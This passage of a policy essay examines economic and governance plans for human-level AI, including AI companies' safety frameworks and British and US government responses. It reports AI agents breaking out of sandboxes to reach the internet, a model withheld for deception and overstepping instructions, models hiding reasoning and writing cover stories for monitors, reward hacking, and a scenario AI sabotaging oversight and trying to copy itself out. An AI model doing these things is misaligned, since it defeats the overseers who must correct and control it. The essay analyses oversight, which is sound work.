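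The third condition depends on unemployment insurance claims, which are currently a poor measure of unemployment. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 haven't risen with unemployment. If insurance covers about 150 million jobs, a claim rate of 5% means 7.5 million claimants. If only 30% of unemployed people claim, 25 million people would be unemployed at that rate, or nearly 15% of the labour force.

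False alarms matter less here. An ordinary recession would also start the extra weeks, but people who lose their jobs in a recession need the money too. Automation-related job losses may also coincide with recessions. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of these losses occur in the first year of recessions.

Legislators could fix much of this by comparing unemployment with its lowest level in the past five years instead of the past year, and by adding a condition based on wages or the share of adults in work. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* proposes an index of job disruption that would count underemployment and lost pay. But the index would trigger its remedy, a tax on companies' equity, only after six months of disruption on a scale not seen since the Great Depression. That threshold may suit such a drastic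 measure, but it would be met far too late to help people who need to pay their rent.

### Taxes on AI

Ordinary profit taxes can discourage investment, but Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments can tax one part of profit, called rent, without this effect. Rent is any return above the normal return, which is what investors need before they will build something. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and investors require $800 million a year. If it would earn $3 billion a year, the rent is $2.2 billion, and a 50% tax on the rent leaves investors $1.9 billion, so they still build it. If it would earn only $1 billion, a 50% tax on the whole return would leave them $500 million, which is less than they require, so they wouldn't build it.

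*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) supports a different tax because, in its model, companies automate too much. Laid-off workers spend less, and most of the resulting loss falls on other companies. For example, if ten companies share a town's customers, replacing one worker might save a company $20,000 but cost the ten a total of $30,000 in lost profits. The company that replaces the worker bears only $3,000 of that loss, so it gains $17,000 even though the group loses $10,000. A $27,000 tax, equal to the other companies' loss, would make the replacement unprofitable.

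In the model, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. Retraining and giving workers shares in companies correct part of it. Basic income and a tax on capital income don't help, because neither changes a firm's incentive to replace the next worker. The model leaves out whether the automation tax is politically feasible and how hard it would be to administer. The result also depends on nobody else replacing the lost spending.

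A government therefore can't rely on one tax to both raise money and slow layoffs. A tax on rents raises money because it doesn't change what companies do, so it won't slow layoffs. A tax on automation does slow them, but it raises less money as it discourages more automation.

Critics have good objections to taxing either automation or rents. Officials would have to decide whether a spreadsheet, a chatbot or a new warehouse layout counts as automation, and companies would relabel whatever they could. A tax in one country would give competitors elsewhere an advantage. Rents are also hard to measure, and they may belong to shareholders abroad or disappear as AI companies undercut one another. The last problem is the least worrying because customers would benefit from lower prices, but it would leave less to tax. These objections are strong against an automation tax while AI's effect on employment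 is uncertain, but weaker against taxing rents, because the alternative is to keep relying on wages that may be shrinking.

### Objections to income guarantees

The usual objection to basic income is its cost. Paying $12,000 a year to about 260 million American adults would take roughly $3.1 trillion before the government taxed any of it back. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that basic income could reduce productivity and the supply of labour, but says some form may become necessary if automation is nearly complete. These effects would matter less in that case, because there would be few jobs left for people to do.

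AI could also make compensation easier to afford. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into those whose skills complement AI and those AI can replace, and examines what tax on the first group would leave nobody worse off. The example below is simpler than the paper's model. It assumes two groups of equal size, in which every worker earned $50,000 before AI.

| Stage | Complementary workers earn | Replaceable workers earn | Tax that restores the replaceable workers' old income | Tax that makes the groups equal |
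|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $60,000 | $45,000 | 8% | 13% |
| Middle | $80,000 | $30,000 | 25% | 31% |
| Late | $300,000 | Nothing | 17% | 50% |

Restoring the old income is hardest midway through the transition, when the losses are already large and the gains are still modest, so a government that finds the early stage manageable shouldn't assume that the rest will be. Keeping the two groups' incomes in a fixed ratio is more demanding, and the tax needed to do so keeps rising as AI improves. The same choice arises in deciding how a basic income should increase. A payment fixed in dollars shrinks relative to a growing economy, while one tied to wages falls when people need it most. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* considers linking the payment to total output or capital instead.

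Another objection is that people want more than money. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues that the goal should be "universal economic dignity" instead of universal basic income. A payment can't replace the standing and company that many people get from a job. But dignity is also hard to keep while facing eviction, so this is a reason to add other support to payments rather than replace them.

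Some supporters of the welfare state doubt that anything new is necessary. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already know how to deal with economic insecurity and that productive technology makes this easier. Most Americans have no job at any given time, if one counts children, retired people and full-time carers. He is right that the tools exist, but they currently rely on workers to pay for everyone else. Expanding them when few people earn wages would also require the new taxes.

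### The choice in each period

If human-level AI arrives **within 20 years**, the order in which governments introduce protections depends on how soon it arrives. In the aggressive AGI scenario, wages collapse after about three years, which is less time than many governments need to build a new benefit. If it arrives by 2031, they would have to rely on existing payment systems, extending unemployment insurance and using tax records to send emergency payments, with legislation drafted in advance. If it arrives in the later 2030s or 2040s, they would have time to introduce a negative income tax and a tax on rents, and to test a trigger in at least one recession.

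If human-level AI arrives **in 20 to 100 years**, shared ownership becomes much more useful because it has time to grow. Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that inequality could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs survive, because more income would go to owners of capital. Suppose the United States put $100 billion a year into a public fund that earned 5% after inflation, then paid out 4% of its value each year to 260 million adults.

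| Years of saving | Size of the fund | Yearly dividend per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.55 trillion | $85 |
| 20 | $3.3 trillion | About $510 |
| 40 | $12.1 trillion | About $1,860 |

Even if AI made the fund's shares worth ten times as much, five years of saving would yield a dividend of only $850. Governments therefore need to start a fund decades before they rely on it. They could also shift taxes gradually from wages to rents, without guessing which year wages will fall.

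If human-level AI comes **later or never**, unemployment insurance that reaches more people is still worth its cost in ordinary recessions, and wage insurance still helps a factory worker whose plant moves abroad. A public fund would pay a modest dividend. A permanent tax on automation would be the worst mistake, because it would discourage companies from buying machines that make workers more productive and, over time, better paid.

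## Do the AI companies have plans?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published documents on how they intend to control very capable models. OpenAI's documents come closest to a working plan, because the company has triggers and a way to stop its models, and has recently used both. But each company makes the final decision about its own models, and none has a working plan for the models' effects on work and public services.

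### Google DeepMind's research agenda

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) treats AGI as plausible by 2030. It sorts the dangers into four kinds: people misusing AI, AI with aims of its own, mistakes by AI, and structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. The paper deals mainly with the first two.

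To prevent misuse, the company would test models for dangerous abilities, limit who can use the dangerous ones, and protect the model weights from theft. It has two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is better training, in which AI assistants help people judge answers too hard for them to check alone. The second assumes that training has failed, so the company treats the model like an employee who may be a spy, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

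This approach suits a short timeline because both lines of defence extend methods that developers already use. But it is a research agenda, and it doesn't specify what would make the company hold back a model or who would give the order. A separate document, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets capability thresholds, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it is still unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment without the executives' consent.

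### OpenAI's thresholds and off switch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

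In hacking, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Astra was the first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The conditions for Critical are specific enough for an outside expert to test. The required response is vaguer, because OpenAI's leaders decide what counts as reducing a risk "sufficiently".

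OpenAI tightened its rules for training after the July accident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new system on 18 November 2026, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes it in detail. A model goes through three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains the model in isolated environments with no internet connection. The company doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm at this stage, so it relies on isolation and monitoring.
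2. **Internal deployment.** Staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor.
3. **External deployment.** Outside experts also test the most capable models, and OpenAI investigates suspicious users after release.

A central system called the Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. OpenAI also continually tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

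A real breach tested the system on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. The off switch works in 35 seconds, but that is little help while people are still deciding whether to use it. Under a rule from August, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. If this alert came under that rule, the response took about five times as long as allowed.

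OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. Rehearsals and minor accidents should improve a plan in this way. The company has also let in outside organizations, which may notice what its own staff miss. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on site.

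Some of the plan is still an aspiration. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments required of engineers in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard a "north star" and admits it will be hard to reach.

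### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four triggers:

- AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
- People rely on AI so heavily that it could plausibly sabotage safety work.
- AI can automate, or dramatically speed up, the research of a top team.

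For each trigger, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the steps in the second column on its own.

The fourth trigger is the most relevant to human-level AI. It applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress happen in one, so if computing power and better methods normally improve AI ninefold a year, the doubled pace would improve it 81-fold (9 × 9).

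METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which puts the company near this threshold, if not over it. There is room for argument because the policy compares the new pace with the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models, and METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. In November, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

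Once the fourth trigger applies, Anthropic plans to do unusually ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for threats from both staff and models. It will also publish a risk report explaining why it believes the benefits justify the risks. At least one outside expert will review the report, after Anthropic has made that judgment itself.

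Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public targets instead of hard commitments, and it met at least one of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February goal of building, by January 2027, a system that finds ways around the company's weapons safeguards as well as hundreds of paid outside testers could. Anthropic reported success in October. A nonbinding target with a date and a measure can evidently get work done, but it is less likely to stop work that a company badly wants to continue.

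### Pledges that the companies weakened

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that earlier versions linked each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on all developers together. If a careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy's lead author adds that the company could always have revised its promises, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that they were binding.

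Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic has now largely given up hard barriers to releasing models and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable itself. He still thinks dropping a promise openly is better than breaking it silently.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute. At about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify. They also leave open what would start the pause, what would end it, and who would judge.

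Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI says it will press for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

Anthropic is right that an indefinite pause by one company would achieve little if several rivals were close behind. But a promise is most useful when the company would rather not keep it, and one that depends on every rival agreeing will rarely apply. A company could instead commit to a short pause of fixed length, say one month, whenever its own alarm goes off. It would lose little of its lead, and rivals and governments would have time to respond. OpenAI's pauses in August and September suggest that a leading company can withstand a short pause.

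### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades the companies twice a year. For the Summer 2026 index, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The panel included Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The experts used public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered.

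Existential safety covers a company's strategy for preventing AI from destroying humanity or its future, its internal monitoring and control, its technical research, and its support for outside researchers.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
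| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI both got D+ on existential safety, although some press accounts said that no company did better than D. The index's text says that none exceeded C-, which is true but makes the results sound better than they are. The panel called the companies' efforts in this domain "entirely inadequate". It also questioned their reliance on inspecting a model's workings and reading its reasoning, because spotting a dangerous aim doesn't remove it.

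The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral examiner. It organised the 2023 pause letter that Russell signed and an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and it says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure". Two of the indicators are whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, so they can't explain the low grades for existential safety.

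Each expert also chose how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the panel disagreed. Letter grades exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, and a 2.3 would probably have kept it at C+. But the gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much too large to dismiss as an effect of letter grading.

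Much has also happened since 3 June. In July, the institute told OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff used it widely. OpenAI's November rules require tests before such use, though the July accident is a more likely reason than the index. Anthropic came first in the index, but the institute condemned the company in November for racing to build AI that improves itself.

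### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's conduct in August is the best evidence that a company's framework can affect what it does. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might be Critical in hacking, and it slowed the model's development. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason.

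But the delay was short. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were good enough, and it released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The company had done a lot in that time, but it set the standard, ran most of the tests and judged the results itself.

Later that month, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

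Abandoning a leading model loses a company money and prestige, so OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of commitment than any policy document. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do the same next time. The framework's High and Critical levels describe a model's abilities, but Astra failed because of its behaviour, so outsiders couldn't have used those levels to work out how much deception OpenAI would tolerate. Publishing that limit in advance would make it harder for OpenAI to relax it for a more valuable model.

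### Doubts inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

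They described two technical problems. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in training, including by getting around safety limits. The most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or written cover stories for the people monitoring them. The second problem is especially bad for OpenAI's plan, which depends on monitoring at the research stage. OpenAI has detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as well as what it writes. These could catch some deception, but nobody has shown that they would catch it reliably in a model smarter than its overseers.

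Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what share of the staff agrees with them, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to reporters. But the sources know about models that outsiders can't test, and some of their colleagues have said similar things publicly. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

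The sources also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In August, Anthropic had said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In February, it had dropped its written pledge to pause. Its conduct in November was therefore stricter than its policy required, which counts against the view that these companies will only do the minimum.

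A pause on releases leaves the models running inside the company, where OpenAI's July accident began. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it at any time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to want all AI companies to have less discretion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Such laws would supply the outside authority that the companies' own plans lack.

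### Plans for everyone else

The companies' plans for AI's effects on society are much thinner. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper largely sets aside structural risks. Anthropic's scaling policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage rules and research on societal impacts. None of the safety index's 37 indicators concerns jobs or incomes, so a company's score does not depend on whether it has a plan for displaced workers.

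The companies do have economic proposals. Anthropic has linked policies to three levels of unemployment, and researchers at Google DeepMind have compared measures such as a negative income tax. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) has a section on "workforce and economic transition". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes further, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

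These are mostly suggestions for others to carry out. The table compares them with the two better-developed plans for controlling models on the five parts of a working plan. The ratings are judgements about what the companies have published.

| Part | OpenAI's plan for control | Anthropic's plan for control | Their plans for society, with Google DeepMind's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | Yes, but leaders can overrule the safety group | Yes, but Anthropic judges its own case | Left to governments |
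| Trigger | Yes for capabilities, unclear for behaviour | Yes, but open to argument | Unemployment levels, from Anthropic only |
| Prepared action | Delay, isolate or switch off a model | Stronger safeguards, with no promised pause | Proposals for legislation |
| Resources | Substantial | Substantial | Mostly research and advice |
| Rehearsal or test | Yes, including a real breach | Yes, for some safeguards | No |

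A company can't raise taxes or pay unemployment benefits, so it would be unfair to expect one to produce a complete plan for society. But it controls a model's release date and price, and it knows what the model can do months before any ministry does. OpenAI and others argue that releasing AI gradually helps people adapt. A company could also test each new model on the work of, say, fifty large occupations. If the model completed most of an occupation's tasks without correction, the company could send the results to labour ministries 90 days before release and pay into a fund for retraining.

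Ninety days' notice is too short to create a new benefit, but it is enough to hire staff for job centres and activate an existing scheme. It would be of little use to a ministry that had no scheme to activate. Companies would object that rivals could release similar models without waiting. The same problem led Anthropic to drop its pause, and a legal duty on every company would solve it within a country.

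## Do governments have plans?

Governments can do things about human-level AI that no company can, such as paying benefits, changing the law and negotiating with rival countries. By December 2026, no major government had published a working plan for it. Britain had careful scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030 but hadn't decided what to do in any of them. The European Union had legal powers over AI models but no public plan for using them in a crisis. The United States had recently agreed deadlines with AI companies, but there was no penalty for missing them.

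### How Britain built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) came out in June. The office advises ministers, and it prepared the scenarios with the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute, which tests models. The method dates from a first set of scenarios in 2023:

1. Officials consulted more than 70 experts and chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly to AI's future and are hard to predict.
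2. For each factor, they described two plausible extremes for 2030. Five factors with two extremes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. They checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense, which left 13.
4. The experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative, and officials wrote each one up as a story.

For the 2026 edition, officials rewrote the evidence and the stories. They also made labour displacement a separate, sixth factor, because how widely people use AI is a different question from whether it replaces them. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every factor. A high score can be good or bad. A 5 for security means AI stays under control, while a 5 for displacement means it mostly replaces workers.

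| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three paths. If progress slows, AI in 2030 beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues at its present pace, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. If progress accelerates, AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Three of the five scenarios therefore have AI at or near human level by 2030. The office chose the scenarios for variety and declined to estimate how likely any of them is, so this count is not a 60% forecast.

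Parts of the document have aged quickly. The lowest level on its capability scale for 2030 is AI that supports scientific discoveries but can't make breakthroughs by itself. A few months after publication, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The first set had a similar problem, because officials wrote it in 2023 but didn't publish it until April 2025. According to METR figures that the office cites, the length of programming task that AI could complete about half the time grew 180-fold, from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

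### What happens in Take-Off

In Take-Off, AI begins to automate AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost everything. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access to new systems months after the US government does, and the public waits several months more. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind.

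During training, the leading system acquired a goal of resisting human control, and its operators didn't notice. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its freedom. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials dismiss the worry because they are in an arms race and each fix appears to work. By then, the system runs critical services.

The economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War, yet unemployment is above recession levels. Only half of the people AI replaces find new jobs, and many of those jobs pay less. Managers still approve the important decisions, but they mostly rubber-stamp advice they can't understand. A short outlook to 2040 adds that by then robots may do most physical work too, and that AI with dangerous aims could threaten humanity's existence.

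Governments rarely publish anything this bleak, and the story is specific enough to be useful. A hospital manager can ask which hospital systems would be hard to switch off, and a diplomat can ask what Britain could offer Washington in return for earlier access.

However, the only scenario with superhuman AI is also the one in which AI escapes control. Officials therefore can't use the set to examine a world in which superhuman AI stays under control and the problems come from lost wages or from whoever owns the system. The set also has no scenario in which AI that only matches people is badly out of control. These combinations matter because safety and integration can fail separately.

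### From a scenario to a decision

The office suggests three ways for departments to use the scenarios. In *backcasting*, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there. In *stress testing*, they check an existing policy against all five scenarios to see where it would fail. They can also imagine *shocks*, such as a safety check that fails because nobody can test a general system on every possible use.

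Suppose a government stress-tests a plan to offer retraining courses to office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In Slow Burn, the losses are mostly in junior roles in a few industries, so existing colleges could probably cope. In Augmented Growth, many new jobs involve supervising AI, so more courses would be worth the money. In Transformation Economy, as in Take-Off, half of the displaced workers find no new job. If a million people lost their jobs, 500,000 would still need an income, and courses do little for people when employers aren't hiring.

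The test shows that retraining isn't enough in two of the five scenarios. To turn that finding into a plan, the government would have to choose a trigger, such as half of laid-off office workers still being out of work after six months. It would then need to design a payment, find the money and choose an organisation to send it out. *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves all of this to departments. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six steps that the office recommends. One is to ask what officials would need to measure to know which future was approaching, which means identifying triggers that the scenarios don't supply.

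The document states near the top, "This is not a statement of policy." It also leaves out anything the British government might do in response. Officials can't test a new policy against a scenario that already assumes one, as the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explained for the first set. But the office also concludes that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm without government intervention, so somebody has to decide what that intervention will be.

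Leaving out likelihoods is harder to defend. A department with a limited budget has to give some scenarios more weight than others, and without published estimates it can choose whichever one suits it. The office could have published a range of estimates from its experts alongside the scenarios.

### Has any department acted on them?

The Department of Health and Social Care has published the most advanced planning work. It kept the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped the two in which progress slows, because it assumed that AI would become highly capable. Its officials extended the three scenarios further into the future and asked how each would affect patients, staff, hospitals and social care. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and used the answers to revise the scenarios.

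The department wanted to find actions that would work in several futures. The published case study describes how it searched for them, but doesn't name any actions it found or policies that changed as a result. The case study also shows that a department can't really avoid judging how likely scenarios are, since dropping the slow ones gave them a weight of zero for this exercise. That is reasonable for testing how the health service copes with extreme change, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how many radiologists to train.

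The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government used the 2023 scenarios to test policies, but again gives no examples. No department appears to have published a decision it made because of either set, though some may have made such decisions privately.

Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops for the new scenarios. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits and runs the job centres, isn't listed among them, even though two of the scenarios have unemployment at or above recession levels. A separate Future of Work Unit, shared between departments, is studying AI and jobs in more detail.

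Britain has some other parts of a plan. The AI Security Institute can test models, and in October ministers proposed letting officials inspect AI companies. If Parliament approved these inspections and the emergency powers that some members of the House of Lords want, Britain would have a response ready, but it would still need to decide what should trigger it.

### The White House accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that it is about AI in general, despite its name. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The vice-president said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies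 to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The accord had no dates at first. In early December the companies agreed to the dates below (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
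| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is complying |

Dates are an improvement, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also be in place a month before the standards they might audit against, and those standards are internal, so a company could choose ones that are easy to meet. The first two commitments require little of OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have safety teams and outside evaluators, but more of companies like xAI, which got an F in the summer's AI Safety Index.

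The pledges are voluntary. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but officials can't enforce it if a company misses a deadline. Compliance with an earlier executive order is also voluntary. According to GovExec (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government 30 days to review a powerful new model before public release. That is slightly longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release, but any review before release would miss accidents such as OpenAI's in July.

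### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House has also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI.

The task force's first decision was to commission a risk report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Jobs and incomes aren't on the list, which is odd for a government that gets much of its revenue from taxing wages, although other parts of the administration could take up the subject.

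The task force's most practical work is a system for reporting accidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a channel through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force has already dealt with one case, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. Its leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated".

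They haven't explained what they would do if a company reported late. The first meeting didn't cover new laws or rules, and Clayton wants the task force to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). A government can avoid most regulation and still decide in advance who would do what in an emergency.

### A Pentagon committee on AGI

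One American body does have preparing for AGI among its legal duties. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the secretary of defence to establish it by 1 April 2026. Its members include the deputy secretary of defence and the deputy heads of the armed services, and it has to meet at least once every three months. Its duties include:

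- writing a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AI that approaches or reaches AGI;
- analysing which technologies could lead to AGI, over several time horizons;
- assessing what rival countries are doing and how to defend against their AI;
- working out how commanders could override AI systems, and what money, staff and infrastructure the military would need.

The committee has to report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified parts of its report. Its mandate is better than most because it covers human control and resources as well as forecasts, and because the committee's members are senior enough to change budgets.

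But the committee deals only with the military, and the law that created it expires on 31 December 2027. If AGI arrived in 2036, the committee would have been gone for eight years unless Congress had renewed it. Staffing could be a problem too. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that by February only three of ten posts were filled at another Pentagon office, which has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022.

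Some members of Congress are considering whether the government should build AGI, as well as how to prepare for it. An amendment offered in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require an assessment of whether the defence department should lead a single, highly secure project to develop AGI. The assessment would cover emergency response plans and the chain of command. These are the right things to settle before starting such a project, because its leaders could attempt a coup.

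As of December, the United States has mostly appointments and due dates. By mid-February 2027, the task force's 120 days will be over, the committee's report will be due, and all five of the accord's deadlines will have passed. It will then be much easier to judge whether the country has the beginnings of a plan.

### The European Union's unused powers

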